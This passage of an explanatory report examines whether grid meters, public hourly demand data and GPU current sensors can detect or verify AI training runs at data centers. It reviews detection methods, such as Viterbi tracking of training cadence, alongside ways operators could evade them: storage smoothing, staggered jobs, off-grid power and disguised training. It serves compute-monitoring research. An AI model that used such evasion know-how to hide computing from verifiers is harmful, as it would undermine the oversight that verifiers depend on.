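
The revenue meter shows the same 75 MW in each case. Batteries could also supply the difference for a time, and some DCFlex projects will test flexible cooling, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*.

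The speed of the response doesn't show whether a site paused its computing or switched to its own power. A site could cut its grid demand within seconds while its computers ran normally, if batteries supplied power until its generators started. Demand in the hours after an event may give a clue, because paused jobs leave a backlog that could keep demand high, while work powered by generators doesn't fall behind. But a site that normally runs at full power would show little extra demand as it caught up.

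A PMU might give better evidence if the site's load swings with a training cycle. Limiting GPU power slows the computing part of each cycle, so the swings should become less frequent. If a one-second cycle includes 0.7 seconds of computing, and the computing runs 20 percent slower, the cycle lengthens to about 1.18 seconds and its frequency falls from 1 to 0.85 Hz. If generators took over a whole building instead, its swings would disappear from the grid. These predictions follow from how synchronous training works, and the Phoenix trial didn't test them.

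Generator records are more useful. Under the Texas law, a utility might know that a 200 MW site has 120 MW of backup generators. If the site draws 140 MW less from the grid for three hours and has no large batteries, its consumption must have fallen by at least 20 MW. The generators' actual output would give the exact figure. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026) discuss a proposed rule that would specify real-time telemetry for on-site generators that don't export power.

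Program paperwork can also help, because NAESB's standard data fields include one for whether a demand response asset reduces load, generates power or does both. For a site that does both, an investigator would still need readings from the event itself.

### Why volunteers aren't typical

Customers join paid programs when the payment is worth more to them than the work they delay. Sites with spare capacity, backup generators or work that can wait are therefore more likely to volunteer than a company hurrying to finish an expensive training run. Even if ten volunteers can each cut their load by 25 percent, a typical training campus might not be able to do the same.

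Faster grid connections may attract a different group of companies. A company might accept flexible service to open its campus a year earlier, even if each cut in power use is costly. It would also have a strong reason to install generators or batteries, so its computers could keep running through every cut.

Compulsory programs cover companies that wouldn't volunteer, but they produce very few events. Under the Texas law, ERCOT can order large data centers to use backup power or cut their load only after it has tried nearly everything else, so years could pass before a site receives an order and its response can be observed.

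## Can training runs be found in public hourly demand data?

Training runs probably can't be found in public hourly demand data, at least in the data that the United States now publishes. The main national series gives one demand figure an hour for each balancing authority, and in a large area a single data center's load is smaller than the usual error in predicting that figure. A very large site in a small area could stand out, but the data would show only that something had started using a lot of power.

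### What is public

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has collected hourly demand from balancing authorities in the 48 contiguous states since July 2015 through a survey called Form 930. In *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020) describe these as the public demand data with the finest time resolution for that whole area.

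Each figure is the average demand over an hour, rounded to a whole megawatt. EIA's instructions for the form require a first figure within 60 minutes after the hour ends and another the next morning, which may differ. EIA (2016) said in its user guide that it put the first figures online about 90 minutes after the hour ended, but held back data from ten authorities, including Seattle City Light, for two days.

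Some balancing authorities also calculate demand for smaller zones within their areas, and they have up to a month to report those figures. A zone can still be very large. Demand in PJM's Dominion zone was 17,448 MW just before the July 2026 event.

FERC publishes a separate set of hourly demand figures, which utilities file once a year on Form 714. These are useful for studying past demand but come out too late to detect a training run in progress.

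An hourly total for data centers alone would be much more useful, but ERCOT's published figures for large loads don't provide one. In conference slides from NERC, ERCOT lists 5,728 MW of large loads in operation, 3,058 MW approved but not yet operating, and 14,123 MW with approved planning studies. These figures group projects by their stage in the connection process and don't show how much power the sites used in any hour. They also leave out large loads that didn't go through that process.

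### How errors get into the figures

Balancing authorities typically don't calculate demand by adding up customers' meters. They measure the output of power plants and the flows across the area's boundary, then subtract:

demand = net generation − net exports

If plants generate 50,000 MW and the area exports 2,000 MW, demand is 48,000 MW. If a faulty link drops a 300 MW plant from the total, reported demand falls by 300 MW even though customers are using the same amount of electricity.

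On-site generators cause a similar problem. According to EIA, the hourly data include only generators that the balancing authority manages or whose operation it can see. If the balancing authority can't see a campus's generators, reported demand includes only the power that the campus takes from the grid.

EIA's 2016 guide lists many errors by individual authorities. PJM's reported exchanges with its eight neighbours didn't match the figures from any of them. Several authorities mishandled the change to or from daylight saving time, which can shift readings by an hour for days or months. Seminole Electric Cooperative in Florida reported zero demand for an entire day. The authorities may have fixed these problems since, but the older data could still contain them.

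Ruggles and colleagues found that 2.2 percent of hourly demand values were missing as of September 2019, and another 0.5 percent were implausible or suspicious. Eleven of the 54 authorities they analysed were missing more than 1,000 hours of data over four years. Most of the gaps were in small and mid-sized areas, where a large data center would otherwise be easiest to see.

EIA can erase evidence of a training run when it replaces missing or anomalous demand values. In calculating regional and national totals, it substitutes the balancing authority's own demand forecast if it has a reliable one, and that forecast wouldn't include an unexpected load. Otherwise, EIA repeats the value from the previous hour or from the same hour the day before.

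Cleaning the data could also remove a real loss of load if the drop was large enough, because Ruggles and colleagues' software flags isolated one-hour jumps as probable errors. Catalyst Cooperative, which publishes cleaned American energy data, uses screening rules that Ruggles helped to develop, according to its *Timeseries Imputation*. The original values are therefore a better starting point for finding sudden changes.

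### Has anyone found a data center this way?

No one appears to have published a case of detecting a training run, or even an individual data center, in public hourly demand data, though researchers have used the data for other purposes.

*The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) uses hourly demand from 2025 as the background for a simulation of data centers that shift their work to hours when power is cheap. The simulated computing jobs come from a record of an Alibaba cluster, and the data centers' capacities come from public information about real facilities. The paper doesn't test whether those facilities' actual consumption can be found in the demand data.

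*Carbon Explorer* (2022) uses EIA's hourly data to study how much renewable power is available to Meta's data centers. It places three of them, in Illinois, Virginia and Ohio, in PJM's area. If Meta moved computing work that draws 50 MW from one of these sites to another, PJM's total demand would hardly change.

*Estimating Sleep & Work Hours from Alternative Data* (2020) uses hourly demand from Form 714 to estimate when people in American cities sleep and work. This is a more promising use of the data than looking for training runs. Millions of people follow similar routines, so their demand rises and falls together, but nothing else in the area follows a training run's schedule.

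### How large are the sites compared with their areas?

Dominion's figures for northern and southern Virginia are some of the best public evidence of how much power data centers use. The table's first four rows are Dominion's maximum loads for clusters of data centers, from Wharton's presentation. The last row is the 100 MW site whose power swings Dominion traced in 2025. The percentages compare each load with demand just before the July 2026 event.

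| Load | Size | Share of Dominion zone | Share of PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County cluster | 4,248 MW | 24% | 4.2% |
| Prince William County cluster | 2,186 MW | 13% | 2.2% |
| Mecklenburg cluster | 519 MW | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| East Richmond cluster | 384 MW | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Single site | 100 MW | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Only the two largest clusters make up a big part of the zone's demand, and each contains many data centers. Weather alone can change the zone's demand by far more than the largest single site could. The zone's two highest peaks so far were both about 25,200 MW, on a 13°F day in February 2026 and a 100°F day in July 2026. Demand on the July morning in the table was almost 8,000 MW lower.

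### How long would an analyst have to average?

Suppose a training run raises a data center's load by 300 MW and holds it there. To find the increase, an analyst could predict each hour's demand from the weather, the time of day and past demand, then look for a lasting gap between the predictions and the reported figures.

Tests by Ruggles and colleagues give a rough idea of how accurate such predictions can be. The researchers hid known readings and estimated them from other areas' demand, the readings an hour before and after, and the usual pattern for that time of year. The average error was 3.5 percent, ranging from 1.3 to 11 percent across areas. A forecast would probably be less accurate because it can't use the reading from the following hour.

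This example assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 2 percent in a large area with 100,000 MW of demand, and 4 percent in a small area with 2,000 MW. A typical error is then 2,000 MW in the large area and 80 MW in the small one. In a single hour, the 300 MW step would be too small to distinguish from the large area's errors but would stand out clearly in the small area.

Averaging over more hours reduces the error. If each hour's error is independent of the others, averaging over N hours divides it by √N. For the step to be at least three times the remaining error:

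N = (3 × hourly error / step)²

For the large area, that is (3 × 2,000 / 300)² = 400 hours, or about 17 days.

But forecast errors aren't independent. If a day is hotter than forecast, demand will probably be higher than forecast all afternoon, so several hourly readings provide little more information than one. If the correlation between errors is ρ one hour apart, ρ² two hours apart, and so on, an analyst needs about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many hours of data as if the errors were independent. With ρ = 0.9, that is 19 times as many.

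| Area's demand | Step | Independent errors | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MW | 300 MW | 400 hours (17 days) | 7,600 hours (over 10 months) |
| 100,000 MW | 100 MW | 3,600 hours (5 months) | 68,000 hours (almost 8 years) |
| 2,000 MW | 300 MW | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2,000 MW | 100 MW | 6 hours | About 100 hours (4 days) |

An analyst could improve the predictions by comparing the area with its neighbours, which often have similar weather. Halving the hourly error would cut the number of hours of data needed to detect a step by three-quarters. Detecting the 300 MW step in the large area would still require almost three months of data.

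Averaging doesn't remove lasting changes in demand, such as those from population growth or new factories. The Dominion zone's summer peak rose from 23,127 MW in 2024 to 25,192 MW in 2026, or about 1,000 MW a year. At that rate, demand would grow by more than 800 MW during the ten months needed to detect a 300 MW step in the large area.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows when the run started. Searching every hour for an unexplained increase would produce false alarms. If errors were independent and normally distributed, about 12 hours a year in each area would exceed three standard deviations by chance.

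### The July 2026 event in hourly averages

The load transfer of 22 July 2026 is a useful test because it involved about 3,800 MW of data-center load, far more than any single training run uses. That load left the grid at about 07:56, and most of it returned within 30 minutes.

The largest effect on the hourly averages would come if all of the load left at 07:56 and stayed off until 08:26. Four minutes of the outage would then fall in the hour ending at 08:00 and 26 minutes in the hour ending at 09:00:

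3,800 × 4/60 ≈ 250 MW

3,800 × 26/60 ≈ 1,650 MW

These limits are calculated, not read from the published data. The two dips would be 0.25 and 1.65 percent of PJM's total demand of about 100,000 MW. Even the larger dip is smaller than the 2,000 MW hourly error assumed above. Demand also tends to rise at that time on a summer weekday, so the event might appear only as a slightly slower rise.

The event would be easier to see in the Dominion zone's figures, where the dips would be 1.4 and 9.4 percent of the earlier load. The larger dip would be about 2.4 to 4.7 times the typical hourly error of 2 to 4 percent. But if the load had returned at a steady rate over the 30 minutes, that dip would shrink to about 710 MW, or 4.1 percent, which an analyst could easily miss.

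A 300 MW training run that stopped for half an hour would lower average demand in any one hour by at most 150 MW. That is 0.15 percent of PJM's demand and 0.9 percent of the Dominion zone's.

Even a clear dip wouldn't show whether the computers had stopped. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be hard to establish even from voltage and current recordings at the data center's own grid connection. In the paper's simplest model, a site that keeps 80 percent of its equipment connected at full demand produces the same readings as one that keeps everything connected but cuts its computing demand by 20 percent. Rapid changes during the disturbance can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but an hourly average removes those changes.

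### Why a lasting step usually means growth

A lasting 300 MW increase in a small balancing area would most likely mean that a new facility had opened or an existing one had expanded. Operators have a strong reason to keep an expensive data center busy. When one training run ends, another run or other work can replace it, and the site's load may barely change. The clearest increase would then come when the site first entered service, and later training runs might not be visible in the data.

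A new factory or cryptocurrency mine could cause the same step increase as a data center, and so could the failure of on-site generators that the balancing authority doesn't track.

Changes in accounting can also create a step in reported demand. In December 2018, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation's balancing area merged into PJM's. The area's demand averaged less than 500 MW, so the merger could have raised PJM's reported demand by up to that amount without any new load. According to EIA's 2016 guide, some authorities' reported demand changed significantly when they switched from counting commercial arrangements to counting physical power flows.

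An analyst could rule out some of these explanations with construction permits, satellite images or company announcements. A step up in demand that coincided with the opening of a known campus would be good evidence that the campus was drawing power, but it wouldn't show what the computers were doing.

### Why a 10 MW load blends in

Smaller sites are even harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 GPUs draws about 10 MW continuously. That is 0.01 percent of PJM's demand. In the 2,000 MW area from the earlier example, detecting a 10 MW step would take 24 days if errors are independent and more than a year if they are correlated. One hundred H100s would draw about 0.1 MW, which is less than the rounding in EIA's figures.

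Koopmanschap and Barten consider what an investigator could learn from utilities' customer records, which are much more detailed than the public data. A steady 10 MW load would be visible there, but it could belong to many kinds of customer, including data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

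An operator could also keep such a site out of both the utility's records and the public demand data by generating its power off the grid.

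## Can a power trace distinguish training from other computing?

A power trace can probably reveal the regular rhythm of a large training run, but it can't distinguish training from other work with the same rhythm. For whole data centers, nearly all the evidence comes from simulations. Tests on real hardware have used sensors in or beside the GPUs, which pick up details that a meter at the delivery point would miss.

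### A simulated data center

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham consider a site whose operator says it runs only inference but may be training a large model. They had no power recordings from a real facility, so they generated artificial ones.

For training, they used the load model that Ko and Zhu built for their study of grid oscillations. The length of a training cycle in seconds is:

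T = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξ)]

Here f₀ is the run's normal cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and ξ is a random variation, typically 10 percent. At 0.8 Hz, a cycle lasts about 1.25 seconds, and most last between 1.14 and 1.39 seconds. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent on average while the chips communicate.

Suppose a training job draws 100 MW while computing and 70 MW while communicating, and computing takes up 67.5 percent of the cycle. If power switches abruptly between the two levels, the main oscillation has an amplitude of (2/π) × 30 × sin(0.675π), or about 16 MW either side of the average.

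The power drop at a given site may be larger or smaller than 30 percent. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power falls by 80 percent during communication, which would make the oscillation much stronger. But software can weaken the oscillation by overlapping communication with computation. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) assume that training software does this effectively in their planning for a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs.

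Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a slow drift in cadence to the model to mimic slowdowns such as those caused by overheating chips. In the simulation, a change in cadence typically lasts about 50 cycles.

Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham built their own model of its power use. They started with a steady load at half of peak power, then added random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with a typical size of 40 percent of peak power, and brief pulses for processing users' prompts. No single frequency dominates, because an inference server constantly adds and removes requests, which changes the timing of its work.

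The inference workload was deliberately made noisy. Its power draw fluctuates more than training's in the relevant range of frequencies, but the fluctuations are spread across that range, so no single frequency stands out nearly as much as a training cadence does.

In each simulated data center, one large job accounts for 90 percent of the AI load's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10 percent. The detector must classify the large job as training or inference.

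### Following a drifting cadence

Kimpson, Baker and Graham used Viterbi tracking, which follows a peak in the spectrum as it moves. A simple detector would look for a sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole recording. That works if the cadence is steady, but a drifting cadence spreads its energy over many frequencies and flattens the peak. Researchers had already used Viterbi tracking in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

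The detector divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart. Together, the spectra form a spectrogram, a grid with 36 columns for the frames and 23 rows for frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

It then compares the strength of each frequency with the median for that frame:

L = ln(strength at this frequency) − ln(median strength in this frame)

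A typical cell has an L of about 0, and an L of 3 means the frequency is about 20 times as strong as the median. This normalisation keeps a general rise in activity from looking like a training cadence.

Finally, the detector searches for the path from left to right through the grid with the highest score:

V = (1/N) × max [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the row that the path occupies in frame j. The penalty λ is 1, so the path loses one point for each row it moves up or down. The path can follow a slow drift, but it loses many points if it jumps between unrelated peaks.

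This invented grid shows L for three frequencies over four frames:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

A path that stays at 0.875 Hz has a total of 3.0 + 2.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 5.5 points, so its score is 5.5/4, or about 1.4. The best path moves up one row in frame 3 and another in frame 4. Its total is 3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 11.8 points, less a penalty of 2, so V = 9.8/4 = 2.45.

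The detector works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each cell, so it doesn't have to try all 23³⁶ possible paths through the full grid. In frame 3, for example, the best path to 0.9375 Hz has 3.0 + 2.8 − 1 + 3.1 = 7.9 points, and the detector can discard every other path to that cell.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the detector needs a threshold score. To set it, Kimpson, Baker and Graham scored simulated recordings in which the large job was inference and chose the value that only 1 percent of them exceeded. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

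### Detection in the simulations

At that 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found training in every five-minute recording when the cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. Its lowest detection rate was 96 percent, at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A detector that looked for a fixed frequency found training in 98 percent of recordings with no drift but only 23 percent at a drift of 0.4 Hz.

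Each of these figures comes from 200 simulated recordings with the large training run and 200 without. The 1 percent false-alarm rate means two false alarms in 200 recordings, so it is a rough estimate even for the simulated site.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also be too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest operator would face about three false alarms daily. To avoid this, Kimpson, Baker and Graham combined the evidence from many windows.

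For each window, p is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high. Each window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and the verifier raises an alarm when the product of all the factors exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a p of 1/5,001 and a factor of about 35.4. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, so an obvious training run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes. A window with a middling score has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product.

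This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the large training run. The strongest concealment strategy that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested escaped detection in 13 percent of simulated day-long runs. But in a small training experiment, that strategy needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

### Which meters could detect the cadence?

In the simulations, the detector worked well with a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. It found only 33 percent of training runs with one reading a second, and did no better than chance with one every two seconds. A one-second averaging window was also too long, because it completely removes a 1 Hz oscillation.

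The minimum of two readings a second depends on aliasing. A meter sampling at that rate can correctly represent only frequencies below 1 Hz, but a cadence of 1.3 Hz would appear at 0.7 Hz, where the detector could still find it. Many instruments prevent aliasing by filtering out fast changes before sampling. A sharp filter would remove that signal, so the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

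A faster, filtered meter would also avoid some false alarms. The oscillation at the Texas cryptocurrency mine had a frequency of about 22.5 Hz, but a meter that took two instantaneous readings a second without a filter would show it at 0.5 Hz, which is within the range of training cadences.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham didn't test any grid instruments. The table is an inference from their meter requirements and the instruments' usual settings.

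| Instrument | Usual output | Suitable for this detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | Energy totals every 15 minutes or hour | No: averaging removes the cadence |
| SCADA | A reading every 1 to 5 seconds | No: too slow |
| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Yes, if it measures the site's own current |
| Digital fault recorder | Roughly 1,000 or more samples a second | Only if it records continuously for several minutes |

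The fastest SCADA systems might detect some training runs. With one reading a second, cadences of 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and 1.3 to 1.5 Hz would appear between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz, where the detector can search. Those make up 40 percent of the cadences in the simulation, which may explain why the detector still found a third of the runs. But real SCADA readings often have deadbands and uneven timing, which the simulation left out, so its result is a weak basis for monitoring.

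A PMU is much more promising, because even an M-class unit that reports 30 times a second averages over only about 0.32 seconds, within the half-second limit. An analyst would multiply the PMU's voltage and current to get the site's power, then run the detector on the result.

The PMU would have to measure the current on a line that supplies only that site, because the detector can't identify which of several customers produced a cadence. A PMU that measured only voltage would record a much fainter effect, because the voltage at a strong grid connection changes little when one customer's load swings.

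Two of the power cycles that Dominion's PMUs recorded at the 100 MW data center in Virginia, at 0.4 and 0.7 Hz, are within the detector's range. But without knowing the workload, nobody can say whether a detection of training would have been correct.

### How realistic are the simulations?

Ko and Zhu based their simulated training load on published measurements. They chose a cadence of around 1 Hz because monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near that frequency. They say they couldn't check the complete model against a real site because measurements from next-generation data centers aren't publicly available.

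Some training runs are probably too slow for the detector as designed. Any run with a cycle longer than about 3.3 seconds has a cadence below 0.3 Hz, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives a lower limit of 0.05 Hz, or one cycle every 20 seconds. A 16-second frame wouldn't contain a full cycle at that lower limit.

The detector might still find a slow run through its harmonics. For example, a sharp-edged 0.2 Hz cycle can have harmonics at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. A verifier could also use longer frames to search lower frequencies, but longer frames would be worse at following a cadence that drifts quickly.

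The inference model has less support. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based its structure on how inference software schedules requests, but they assumed the size of the fluctuations and haven't compared the result with measured power. The high detection rates depend heavily on the assumption that inference has no steady rhythm.

The model probably overstates the difficulty of detection in one respect, because it treats inference as a single server system whose power fluctuations grow in proportion to its size. A real site might run 100 independent copies of an AI model, whose fluctuations would partly cancel and be a tenth as large relative to the total load. But if the copies processed large batches of work in step, their combined demand could rise and fall in a regular pattern.

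Before using the detector at a real site, a verifier would need to reset its threshold using recordings from that site. Those recordings would have to contain no large training runs, which is hard to guarantee without another way to check what the computers are doing. A better test of the method would be to run known jobs on many GPUs while recording power outside the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to record multi-GPU training with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

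### Measurements near the chips

Measurements from single GPUs can separate training from inference very accurately, but this accuracy depends partly on signals that a facility meter doesn't record. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered training and inference on 17 language models, plus 25 types of non-AI computing.

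Their classifier labelled each trace as training, inference or non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the GPU was updating the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, which gives it a different power pattern from the calculations before it.

The classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 samples, or about 39,000 a second. That is still 1,300 times as many as a PMU that reports 30 times a second. The study shows that GPUs draw power differently when they do different work, but the same accuracy is unlikely at the edge of a large site.

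A single GPU doesn't have to stop and exchange results with thousands of others, as GPUs training a model in a data center do. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a model on one A100, the training cadence changed the card's power by only about 0.4 percent. They think the large swings at a data center come from many GPUs working in step, so a test on one GPU can't confirm or refute the facility model.

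In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors built into the GPU to record nine values every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, with up to eight GPUs working together.

The classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2 percent of the time. One reading a second was enough because it combined nine signals from each GPU, whereas a facility meter measures only the total power of thousands of GPUs and their cooling. The false-positive rate was about 3 percent, so if 1,000 GPUs were running permitted inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 30 of them in a typical window.

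In both studies, accuracy was lower for some disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari's method also relies on the GPU's own readings, so it would need hardware that prevents the operator from altering them. An external probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

### Checking for undeclared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a classifier that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, rather than learning to recognise training. The operator declares which jobs the GPU will run, and the verifier makes reference recordings of those jobs.

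The study used 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200, at about 200,000 samples a second. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and measured 25 features of each. It then compared new windows with the reference using an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random and scores each item by how many splits it takes to separate it from the rest. Unusual items take fewer splits.

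The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained undeclared training. Kimpson also tested it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, the shortest about five seconds long. The median delay was three seconds, although in 47 episodes an alarm was already on when training began.

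The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. But the GPU was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only about 29 minutes, which is too short to show that false alarms would be rare at a busy inference site. The study's statistical upper limit on the rate of false alarms during inference is about six an hour.

The results also depend on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of later idle time. A verifier would quickly notice that mistake. But if the reference includes training, the monitor can treat it as normal and miss later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with known examples of training.

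A reference also has to cover normal day-to-day variation. In one check, a reference from about four minutes of inference flagged 29 percent of inference windows recorded on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6 percent of the inference windows in the main test.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of prompt processing as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4 percent. Prompt processing keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, much as training does. A classifier that is highly accurate on one set of workloads may still do badly on a new kind of inference.

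### Other loads with a training-like cycle

Prompt processing could also cause false alarms at the facility level. In the simulated inference load, it appears only as pulses a tenth of a second long. But some companies run prompt processing on separate groups of servers, which may repeat their work in a regular cycle under steady demand. Servers that process large batches of stored requests overnight may do the same.

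Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this problem with five simulated loads that weren't training a model:

- a job that carried out every training step but discarded the updates to the model
- a job that calculated those updates but never applied them
- a non-AI program with a cycle similar to training
- an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves
- a power controller that switched up and down at about 0.4 Hz

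Three classifiers scored these loads. Two used several features of the power trace in addition to the path score, and the third used the shape of the power curve. All three classified each of the five loads as training in at least 97 percent of its recordings. More sophisticated software therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the power traces of these loads are so similar to those of training.

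Measurements support part of this result. Kimpson's monitor for a single GPU also flagged every window of a training job that discarded its updates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured one A100 and found that its power controls produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied.

Oscillations from GPU controllers should matter less at a large site because they are independent and partly cancel, while the power swings of GPUs training in sync add up. A single controller for a whole building would be a bigger concern.

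Grid oscillations could also introduce a false cadence. The Texas grid has natural modes at 0.6 to 0.75 Hz, within the detector's search range, and a data center's power may vary slightly when the grid voltage swings. An analyst could check for this by comparing the site's recordings with PMU data from elsewhere on the grid.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest keeping a list of known oscillations at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. A verifier could then ignore a cadence that matches a particular piece of equipment. Building the list would require access to the site.

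If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, the detector may also correctly identify training that is permitted. The cadence alone doesn't show how large the run is or whether it breaks the rules.

### Smoothing the load before it reaches the meter

If operators smooth their load to meet limits like the one ERCOT has proposed, they may also remove the signal that the detector needs. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists ways to reduce the fluctuations, including software changes, smoothing by the GPUs, and energy storage in the racks.

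*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, an August 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the problem at training sites with tens of thousands of GPUs. They tested several solutions on real hardware and in a simulator. Nvidia says its GB200 system lets operators limit how quickly power use rises and falls, and set a minimum level.

A minimum power level reduces the drop in power between computing phases. With a 90 MW minimum, the drop in the earlier training example would shrink from 30 to 10 MW and the main oscillation from about 16 to 5 MW. The GPUs would use extra electricity during the communication phase to maintain that minimum.

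Storage can smooth the load without wasting as much power. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes supercapacitors as a good way to absorb changes that last less than a second, because they can charge and discharge very often with little wear. They can't store enough energy to run the computers for minutes, so a site would still need batteries for backup.

*EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a simple 30-second average, it would leave at most about 1 percent of a 1 Hz oscillation, reducing the 16 MW oscillation to less than 0.2 MW. The detector compares frequencies with one another, so it could still detect the weakened oscillation if other fluctuations shrank by the same proportion. But rack equipment doesn't smooth the cooling load or the meter's noise, and either could hide such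 a small oscillation.

Operators that run several training jobs can also smooth their total power draw without extra equipment. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, so that one job's computing phase coincides with another's communication phase. Two equal jobs with the same cycle length, running half a cycle apart, would cancel each other's main oscillation. The method helps less at a site where one very large job uses most of the power.

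Partial smoothing may not prevent detection. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated power equipment that weakened a band of frequencies near the cadence. Removing half of the oscillation at the centre of that band lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100 percent at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. They didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the whole load, and such storage could remove the cadence completely.

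A verifier could respond by installing a meter between the storage and the computers, where the load still swings. A meter on the storage would also work, because a battery that cancels the training cycle has to charge and discharge at the cycle's frequency. Both options are practical if one large battery serves a whole building. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier would need sensors there too, and the utility's instruments at the delivery point would no longer be enough.

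## Can metered energy show how much computing was done?

Metered energy can give a rough estimate of how much computing a data center did, if the operator is honest about its chips and how it used them. Without that information, the same reading could match widely different amounts of computing, and even perfectly accurate readings are weak evidence against an operator that wants to hide computing.

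### From megawatt-hours to operations

AI developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. An analyst can estimate that number from a meter reading:

operations = (site energy / overhead) × peak operations per joule × utilisation

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. Overhead here is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the GPUs. Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that the training software achieves.

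Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days. It uses 100 × 24 × 90 = 216,000 MWh, or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which is 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules.

Some of that goes to cooling and power conversion, which PUE covers, and some to other equipment such as processors, storage and network switches. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates the energy used for Olmo 3, a family of language models. It multiplies the GPUs' energy by 1.74 for the other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, for a total overhead of 2.09. At that ratio, about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ joules reach the GPUs in the 100 MW example.

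NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's own clusters, gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. At 700 watts, that is 1.41 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA's product page lists a peak speed twice as high, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

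Pedersen and colleagues describe 35 to 50 percent as a healthy range for utilisation. At 40 percent, the estimate is:

3.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1.41 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations

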